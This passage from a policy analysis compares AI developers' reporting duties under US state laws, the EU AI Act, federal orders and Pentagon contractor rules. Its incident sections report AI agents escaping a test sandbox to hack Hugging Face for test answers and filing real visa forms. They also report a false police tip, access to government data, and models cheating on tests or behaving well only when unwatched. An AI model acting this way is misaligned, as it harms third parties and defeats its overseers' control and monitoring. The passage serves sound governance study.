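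A law can cover every frontier developer, including those that decline government funding. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If three of them accepted security funding and its reporting clause, officials would learn nothing from the clause about training at the other two. A funding condition also ends with the funding, perhaps just as the developer's models are becoming more capable.

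The funding agency would also have a conflict of interest. An official who has spent $300 million protecting a company will not be eager to report that it is reckless, and may want to keep it in the programme. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to pay a share of the running costs of the state office that oversees them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

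A badly drafted funding agreement could even reduce what the public learns. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer (section 5). If a federal security contract forbade a company from describing how it protects its model weights, the company could argue that it no longer had to publish that part of its safety framework. No such contract seems to exist, but security agencies often want this kind of secrecy.

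### What three states require

California's SB 53 came first, and the New York and Illinois laws followed its structure. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws in effect cover any major frontier developer in the world, because such companies have users in those states.

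Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally, and the company must review it at least once a year. When the company releases a model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about training data when they release a system to the public.

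The company publishes these documents on its website. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services something more useful, a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know can see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, so the legislature evidently took the fear of leaks seriously.

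On the seven-item yardstick, SB 53 gives a partial view of capabilities, internal use and the protection of weights. But it requires a summary only of "any" assessment, so a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The company also decides what to redact from its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the full version for five years but does not have to send it to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of five hours of chip time on the 100,000-chip cluster.

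New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same kinds of information, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the quarterly summaries. New York's rule is stricter than California's because a company needs the department's written agreement to send the summaries less often. Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to consider asking for that agreement.

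New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so it does not give notice of a particular training run. The company renews it every two years or after a material change, and nothing in the description suggests that starting another run would count as a material change. Unlike California's agency, the department has broad power to make rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it may add reporting requirements. The department might therefore be able to require notice before each large run without new legislation, though a developer could challenge such a rule.

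Illinois also requires audits. Its law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published (Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer may impose its own confidentiality rules). The auditor reports on whether the company complied with the framework requirements and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee the law, and officials there also receive assessments of catastrophic risk.

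Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to outside verification. They should catch a company that promises weekly tests and runs none. But each company still writes its own framework, so one that promises only a test before release could pass the audit without testing anything during training. Illinois therefore covers the same yardstick items as New York, but its information is more likely to be true. New York's legislators dropped a similar audit requirement from their bill.

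In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend giving companies so much discretion. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in mistakes, so the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check it. They concede that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and that SB 53 should not be the final step.

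### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to disclose directly to regulators, while California emphasizes publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, what data it used and how much computing power it needed. It must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request, and publish a summary of the training content.

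The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips to a large training run long before it ends, so they should usually know in advance. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and secure it against theft.

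A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signatories agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on the evaluations, risks and security measures of each model they release. OpenAI's blueprint mentions that American companies have signed the code. The Act and the code at least partly cover every item on the yardstick except internal use and harmful behaviour by the model. They would largely not apply to a model that a company never offered to anyone in Europe.

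### Voluntary channels in Washington

The federal government has no comparable law and relies on requests. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for access to certain advanced models for a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Craig McDonogh of Ethicore Advisors says Trump delayed signing the tougher version after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser, David Sacks (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order (Fortune, 2026).

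The order also has security aims, including protecting American intellectual property from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But sharing a model is voluntary, so a developer could presumably decline and still ask for help with its defences. The order is therefore already close to the separation that companies want. Its history also shows companies bargaining down a request for access that carried no penalty, which suggests they would bargain hard over a binding clause.

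A month of access lets officials run their own tests on the model instead of relying on a document about it, but only when training is finished or nearly finished.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) "during training and deployment" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

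That makes the accord the only American arrangement here that explicitly covers training, but the findings go to the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor and no common test method. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that handles AI policy, has separately told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but that reporting has a different trigger.

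The administration and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so the first may start work without an agreed measure to audit against.

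### How much reaches officials during a run

People who want more oversight than this can point out that most of these channels carry documents that the companies write about themselves, and that few reach a training run while it is under way. The table scores the standing duties and voluntary channels, as they should stand in 2028, on the same 0 to 2 scale as before. It leaves out incident reports, and the scores are again judgements. The European score for data and methods assumes that the AI Office asks for the documentation.

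| Kind of information | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code | June 2026 order | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a training run is planned or under way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing scale and location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and methods | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities measured during training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use inside the company before release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
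| Who can reach the weights, and where copies are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Main recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; Department of Financial Services | The public; state emergency agency | AI Office | Federal agencies | Company boards |

The first half of the reply is largely right. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, which builds on the state laws, a company would write the framework and the report and choose the redactions. She wants reports with set fields and a fixed schedule, an unredacted copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over what the company withholds. The exceptions to company control over disclosure are the month of access under the June order, the Illinois auditor's access to unredacted material, and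 the European Commission's power to demand access to a model and evaluate it. Even these mostly cover models that already exist.

To test the second half, suppose a large developer starts a 90-day run on 100,000 chips in 2028, offers its models in all these places, and cooperates with every voluntary scheme. At 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, the cluster performs 10^20 operations a second and passes the European threshold after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

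| Day | What happens | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The company plans the run | Probably the European notice, since the company can already see that it will pass 10^25 operations |
| 0 | Training starts | Nothing in the United States |
| 2 | The run passes 10^25 operations | The European notice, if not already sent, is due within two weeks |
| 12 | The run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing |
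| 90 | Training ends | A quarterly summary to the states, which may cover only older models |
| 120 | Staff start using the new model widely | Nothing |
| 180 | The next quarterly summary is due | An account of any assessed risk from that use |
| 210 | Federal testers get access | The model itself |
| 240 | The company releases the model | A public transparency report, and a model report to the AI Office |

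So the reply holds for American officials in this example. State officials first hear about the model three months after training ends, and federal testers get it a month later. State officials might hear sooner if staff were using checkpoints during the run and the company had assessed the risks, because the summary at day 90 would then cover those risks. The reply does not hold for Europe, because the Commission would know about the run within about two weeks of its start at the latest. The US government, which might be paying to protect the cluster, would get no equivalent notice.

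The case for putting oversight in law is convincing on coverage, since a law can reach a developer that wants nothing from the government. Supporters could also point out that a law can demand whatever a contract can, and Congress could copy the European notice and require it earlier. But Congress has not done so, and until it does, separating security help from oversight in the United States would leave officials with quarterly summaries in state files and a month with a nearly finished model.

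The state files are not guaranteed either. An earlier presidential order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws. It could do so with one sentence of legislation, while the tests and assessors that OpenAI's framework depends on would take years to put in place.

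Strict separation would also waste expertise. The NSA knows how foreign services steal files and has reason to care how well a new model can hack. A testing centre without that knowledge would have to develop it again. Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring classified intelligence into model testing do not yet exist in usable form. The aviation arrangement suggests a compromise in which one office provides the security help and another receives the information on training, with rules on what they may share. A company would then have less reason to hide an odd login, though it would have to trust those rules.

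## Whether the duties would cover harm done by the models themselves

If one office gave a frontier developer security help and another received information about its training runs, someone would still have to decide which office should be told when a model breaks into another company's computers. Frontier models did several things of this kind in 2026, usually during tests and without being told to. The 72-hour rules require the victim of an intrusion to report it. If they also required a report from a developer whose own model was the intruder, officials could learn far more about model development than they would in the stolen-checkpoint case described earlier.

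### What the models did

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a closed test environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the sequence of disclosures. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. One of the two models behind them was unreleased. (Mackenzie Arnold, of the legal research group LawAI, is not the Arnold who wants military-grade security for AI.)

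On 9 October, Anthropic published a report about things its models had done in tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one on a State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. One was filed in May and the rest in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems.

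In another test, a smaller model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and says the police site marked it as spam, so no detective received it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also describes models exploiting software flaws on outside servers, which is closer to an ordinary break-in.

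In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the government agency Services Australia and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

### Who would have had to report

Neither 72-hour rule requires the intruder to be a person. Both define an incident mainly by what happens to a system or its information. If an AI agent escaped inside a developer's own network and copied controlled Pentagon data, the developer would have to report it just as it would report the same act by a foreign hacker. Both rules are limited, however, by whose system is harmed.

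Hugging Face suffered the breach in July. The Pentagon clause would have required it to report only if it was a contractor and the agents had reached a system with covered defense information. A public platform for sharing models and datasets is unlikely to hold such information. CIRCIA would have required a report if its rule had been in force, Hugging Face was covered and its losses were substantial.

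OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report under either rule. The agents' departure from its test environment was arguably an adverse effect on an OpenAI system, but the Pentagon clause would probably not apply because a hacking test doesn't need controlled Pentagon data. CIRCIA puts the duty on the company that experiences the incident, and as far as anyone has said, OpenAI's own systems lost no data and kept running.

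The table assumes that CIRCIA is in force as CISA proposed it, and that the developer has a Pentagon contract containing the clause but keeps its controlled data away from its tests. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and no agency has ruled on any of these cases.

| Incident | Pentagon clause: developer | Pentagon clause: victim | CIRCIA: developer | CIRCIA: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
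| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No | Only if it held controlled data | Probably not | Yes, if covered and the loss was substantial |
| Anthropic models exploit flaws on outside servers | No | Only if a server held controlled data | No | Only if the loss was substantial |
| 20 false visa applications | No | No, the State Department is not a contractor | No | No, the rule exempts federal agencies |
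| False murder tip | No | No | No | No, nothing was disrupted |
| OpenAI agent reaches Australian government data | No | No | No | No, the victim is a foreign government |

In most of these cases neither side would have reported. Even a Hugging Face report would have left out what matters most about model development. Hugging Face could describe the machines and accounts the agents had used and the data they had reached, but it could not have known what task OpenAI had set, which filters OpenAI had switched off, or that one of the models was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena list the questions whose answers determine how worrying the event was, such as how strong the test environment was, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating, how different the models were from those on sale, and how hard it was to stop them. OpenAI could answer these questions, but Hugging Face could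 not.

In the Philadelphia case, the victim did not know anything had happened. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September, 65 to 74 days after the model sent it, and told the police on day 81. Police called the delay unacceptable. A 72-hour rule that starts when the company discovers the incident would have shortened the delay by less than two weeks, because most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip. In the Australian case, the same rule would have shortened the delay by two to six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

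### Why California's threshold was not met, and Europe's was

Three American states have laws that put a reporting duty on the developer. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use the same definition, although neither law was in force in July. The definition has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or bodily injury
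- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion given earlier
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

An agent that destroyed $900 million of other companies' data without hurting anyone would therefore not meet any of the first three. The theft of a model's weights would not meet them either, unless it led to an injury.

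That left the fourth category for the Hugging Face case, and Arnold and Llerena consider each of its requirements in turn. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they used stolen answers, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, so it was probably not designed to bring out an attack on a real company. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited, far short of 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

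Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about this definition seems right. To find out whether a model deceived its developer or showed a greater catastrophic risk, officials would need the facts a report is supposed to give them. Even when an incident qualifies, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The European Commission has published a form for these reports. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system, directly or indirectly, leads to any of four results:

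- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition requires actual harm, but "serious harm to property" can be far less than $1 billion, and indirect harm counts. DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague.

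OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, conclude that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The definitions suggest at least two ways a later case could escape the reporting duty. An agent could break into a system and leave before doing serious harm. Or the case could involve only a model that the developer has never offered in Europe, which the Act largely does not cover, whereas the agents in July used a second model alongside the unreleased one. The visa applications and the murder tip would probably not be reportable because neither did serious harm to anyone.

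Other American rules already require some disclosure. CNA explained in September that listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. The rule for listed companies may soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, but 20 unprocessed visa forms would be unlikely to count as material. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no injured customer, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

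### The White House statement and what followed

A month before Anthropic's disclosures, the administration's AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly the real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 9 October, after Anthropic had briefed the White House, the Super Intelligence Force told Axios that notification and remediation were a national security duty and "not optional". It said companies must report incidents at once and repair the harm. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, it also said officials would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs and expected full cooperation with law enforcement.

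The statement included no penalties and no way to check whether companies comply. It also does not seem to have a legal basis, since no statute gives the Super Intelligence Force power over private companies' tests. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which implies that the statement had not already made reporting compulsory. Still, a developer that ignored the statement would be taking a risk, because the government buys its products and can investigate it. Clayton also rejected the idea that companies could blame the autonomy of their own agents: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

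At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents, Hoefer writes. Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said it was also looking for ways to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, or until around 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation on 4 October. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That could eventually lead to penalties, but only for conduct that is already illegal.

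The most useful document for drafting a funding condition is the set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published on 16 October for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The practices define an "SI control incident", using the administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises this as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An event can meet either definition without harming anyone outside the company.

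An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. The same event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face. The guidance excludes actions that an outsider tricks an agent into taking, because it treats them as instructed. It would therefore cover a break-in by an agent acting on its own, but not an identical break-in by an agent that a hacker had hijacked.

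The visa applications fit the definition well, because the model had a practice form to work on and used a real one instead. The murder tip is a harder case. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out, and its list of forbidden actions did not include submitting forms, so the company could argue that the model did what it was told. The best reply is that no operator would want its model to lie to the police, so the tip would have breached an implicit limit. Even then, a spam message might not count as "significant".

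### Proposals to repair the reporting rules

GovAI wants reporting rules to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it, and rules on what data developers must keep. The Hugging Face case shows why data rules matter, since the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed were incomplete. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies from some of the consequences of reporting. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and somebody would have to check that the repairs were made and share the lessons with other developers. The EU doesn't require outside investigations or the sharing of lessons.

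Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected hacking ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest a short notice first and a full account once the company has the problem under control. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

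The main candidate in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts the four state categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so any theft of model weights or any loss of control would be reportable. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

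The bill does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary posted on LessWrong, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that reading, the Hugging Face agents would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the visa applications would. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment if the company had been watching, so it might say that it never lost control. Critics would reply that a company has little control over a model that sends forms to the State Department for months before anyone notices. The commentary calls for Congress to define the term.

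It also points out that the bill requires few details in a report and gives officials no power to investigate. The company must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the Commerce Department may require more details by regulation. CNA mentions another federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to escape human oversight.

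### Wording for a funding condition

Copying either 72-hour rule into a funding agreement would leave out most of the 2026 incidents. A condition that covered them could read as follows:

1. The company will notify CAISI within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one of its models took a significant action that nobody at the company had instructed, if the action broke an explicit or implicit limit or affected a person or system outside the company.
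2. This applies to released and unreleased models, during training, testing and internal use, whether or not anyone suffers harm.
3. The notice will give the dates of the action and its discovery, the model and its stage of training, the task, any safeguards the company had switched off, and the outsiders affected, whom the company will tell at the same time. A full account will follow within 30 days.
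4. The company will review the logs of any agent with internet access within seven days and keep them for two years.
5. Every quarter, the company will report the number of near misses for each model and stage of training.

The first item is based on the October guidance but uses the phrase "nobody at the company" so that it also covers hijacked agents. The fourth deals with slow discovery. If Anthropic had reviewed its logs within seven days and reported within another three, Philadelphia police would have heard about the tip by 28 July, 71 days earlier than they did.

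The table compares how each trigger would treat the developer in four cases, the last of which is a theft by human hackers. In the first row, the answer for California comes from the state's officials and the answer for Europe from Bastians and Herbosch, as described above. The other answers are judgements.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | October guidance (voluntary) | Sketched condition |
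|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| False visa applications | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| False murder tip | No | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Hackers steal weights, nobody is hurt | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

A funding agreement would therefore need one clause for thefts and another for harm done by models. As a shortcut, agencies could also require funded companies to follow the October practices, much as the Pentagon's clause relies on published security standards. Companies would then also have to write a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation. Officials could read these assessments only if the agreement allowed it.

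The sketched condition requires individual notices only for "significant" events and quarterly counts of lesser ones. Models often take shortcuts in training, and METR found that they routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If a model attempted 5 million practice tasks in a 90-day run and used a forbidden shortcut in one of every 2,000, there would be 2,500 events, or about 28 a day. Individual notices for all of them would overwhelm CAISI. Quarterly counts could also show whether the model misbehaved more as training went on.

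The last table shows scores for what officials would learn, using the same seven items and 0 to 2 scale as before. The first three columns are for a hypothetical incident like the one at Hugging Face, and the last column is for a quarter in which the company has only near misses to report.

| Kind of information | Victim's CIRCIA report | FRONTIER Act report | Sketched condition, after an incident | Sketched condition, near misses only |
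|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a training run is planned or under way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing scale and location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and methods | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Capabilities measured during training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Use inside the company before release | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who can reach the weights, and where copies are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
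| Total out of 14 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The sketched condition scores 6 because officials would learn what task the company had set and how far an unreleased model had got with it, but not the size of the training run or the model's other test results. Of the reporting duties discussed here that depend on something going wrong, this one would come closest to giving officials routine visibility, since models did something it covers in every month from May to August 2026.

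That frequency may fall even if models behave no better. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour. If other developers do the same, far fewer test agents will reach anyone else's systems, and officials would depend on the near-miss counts. A fall in those counts would not necessarily mean that models had stopped trying to escape. The LessWrong commentary on the FRONTIER Act argues that a developer can train a model to stop trying, or accidentally train it to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see fewer reports either way.

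## Whether companies would report and inspectors would check

The funding conditions described above would inform officials only if developers complied and someone in government understood the information it received. No frontier developer has a record under such a condition, but defence contractors do. The Pentagon's reporting clause has had roughly its current scope since 2015, and government auditors have examined what contractors reported and where those reports went.

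### Late and incomplete reports

The fullest audit is *DOD Cybersecurity* (November 2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. It covers the more than 1,500 compulsory reports that the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center received between September 2015 and the end of 2021. It estimates how prompt and complete they were, with a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

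| Compulsory breach reports, 2015–2021 | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Arrived more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Did not say whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Did not say whether covered defense information was affected | 21% |
| Gave no clear answer on which Pentagon programmes were involved | 20% |
| Included a follow-up report | 11% |

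GAO counted four days instead of three because the data did not show the hour of discovery. Late reporting breaks the rule, but companies probably leave most of the gaps in their reports because they don't know the facts. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO it was unrealistic to expect companies always to have the required facts within three days, and that they generally preferred a complete report to a quick one. Their analysts ask companies for more information, which takes a lot of work, and some companies don't answer.

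In the stolen-checkpoint example, the company identified the missing file as a checkpoint within 30 hours. GAO's figures suggest this was optimistic. A frontier developer probably keeps better logs than a small parts supplier, but it has thousands more servers to search, and its first notice might say only that an outsider had used an employee's login. A funding condition would therefore need a deadline for a second, fuller account, like the 30 days in the sketched incident clause.

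The number of reports also looks low. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, found that 126 contractors reported 248 incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The Pentagon has about 200,000 suppliers. Even if only one in ten held covered defense information, fewer than 1 in 150 of those reported anything in more than three years. Some of the others presumably had no breach, while some had one and either missed it or chose not to report it. The number of reports doesn't show how many contractors are in each group.

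Between 2015 and 2021, contractors sent the DoD Cyber Crime Center 4,371 voluntary reports about activity that did not meet the test for a compulsory report, nearly three for every compulsory one. According to the centre's *Report a Cyber Incident* page, its staff add intelligence to the reports and share warnings with contractors. The number of voluntary reports mildly supports the claim that companies talk more freely to an office that helps them than to one that can punish them, although a few keen companies might account for most of the total. But Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, on "a little bit of reluctance" among companies to share information.

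### Where the reports went

The Cyber Crime Center handled the mandatory reports properly. It posted them on a classified network, sent copies to DCSA and alerted senior officials when an incident was serious enough. But some contractors run networks that connect to the Pentagon's own, and the military's network defenders watch those connections and record incidents in a separate database. GAO found that neither the centre nor DCSA received these records, and that officials at the centre did not know the database contained them.

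AI developers' reports could go to more offices. If a model broke into another company's computers, the developer might owe notices to the Pentagon, CISA, CAISI, agencies in three states and the European AI Office, and the Super Intelligence Force would expect a report too. Each office would have its own form and deadline, and might not know what the others had received.

The Pentagon has also done badly at recording incidents on its own networks, where no company's trade secrets are at stake. Its defenders logged 12,077 incidents from 2015 to 2021, but 91 percent of the records lacked the date of discovery and 68 percent lacked how the attacker got in. Two of the 24 defence units entered 69 percent of the incidents, and only after each one was over. Auditors picked out 30 intrusions and disruptions that might have involved an enemy, and found that the units had sent commanders the required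 special alert about only one.

GAO found two causes. No office was responsible for ensuring that records were complete, and the software requires only 13 of the 46 pieces of information that the Pentagon's manual calls for. Officials said in 2022 that they were working on new instructions and would then decide on better software, so this may have improved. CAISI could easily repeat the failure. If its form let developers leave the number of training operations blank, and nobody was responsible for calling them about it, the monthly reports in the sketched clause could become useless within a year.

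### Self-assessments and the supply of inspectors

Before CMMC, contractors vouched for their own security, and auditors repeatedly found their assurances unreliable. In 2019, at the Secretary of Defense's request, the DoD Office of Inspector General checked a sample of 26 contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place. According to Mitch and colleagues, some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and some managed known software flaws badly. A 2022 audit of 10 academic and research contractors reached the same conclusion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) still listed 24 open recommendations from earlier audits.

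The inspector general also helped the Justice Department with five investigations of contractors' security statements, and all five found inaccurate statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023). Investigators pursue companies they already suspect, and the 2019 sample was not random, so these figures can't show what share of all contractors made false claims. They are still a good reason not to rely on a developer's own score, which is all the current CMMC phase requires.

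If the Pentagon restarted the second phase, it would need many more assessors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025, with 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. If each leader ran one assessment a month, they could complete about 10,400 in a three-year cycle, enough for roughly 5 percent of the 200,000 suppliers. Many suppliers would never need an outside assessment, but if a fifth of the 200,000 did, demand would be nearly four times what the assessors could complete.

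The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that private capacity was outside their control and that senior staff could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

Two other findings matter more for AI. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of the government's security standard, although a replacement came out in May 2024. The bodies that train assessors said updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the rules change, and by then frontier developers may have replaced their models and much of their training method. Pentagon buyers, who decide how much protection each contract requires, know little about the scheme. The programme office wanted about 113,000 of them to take a voluntary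 introductory course within a year of CMMC's start, but seven months after the course opened, 267 had finished it.

### Penalties for false statements

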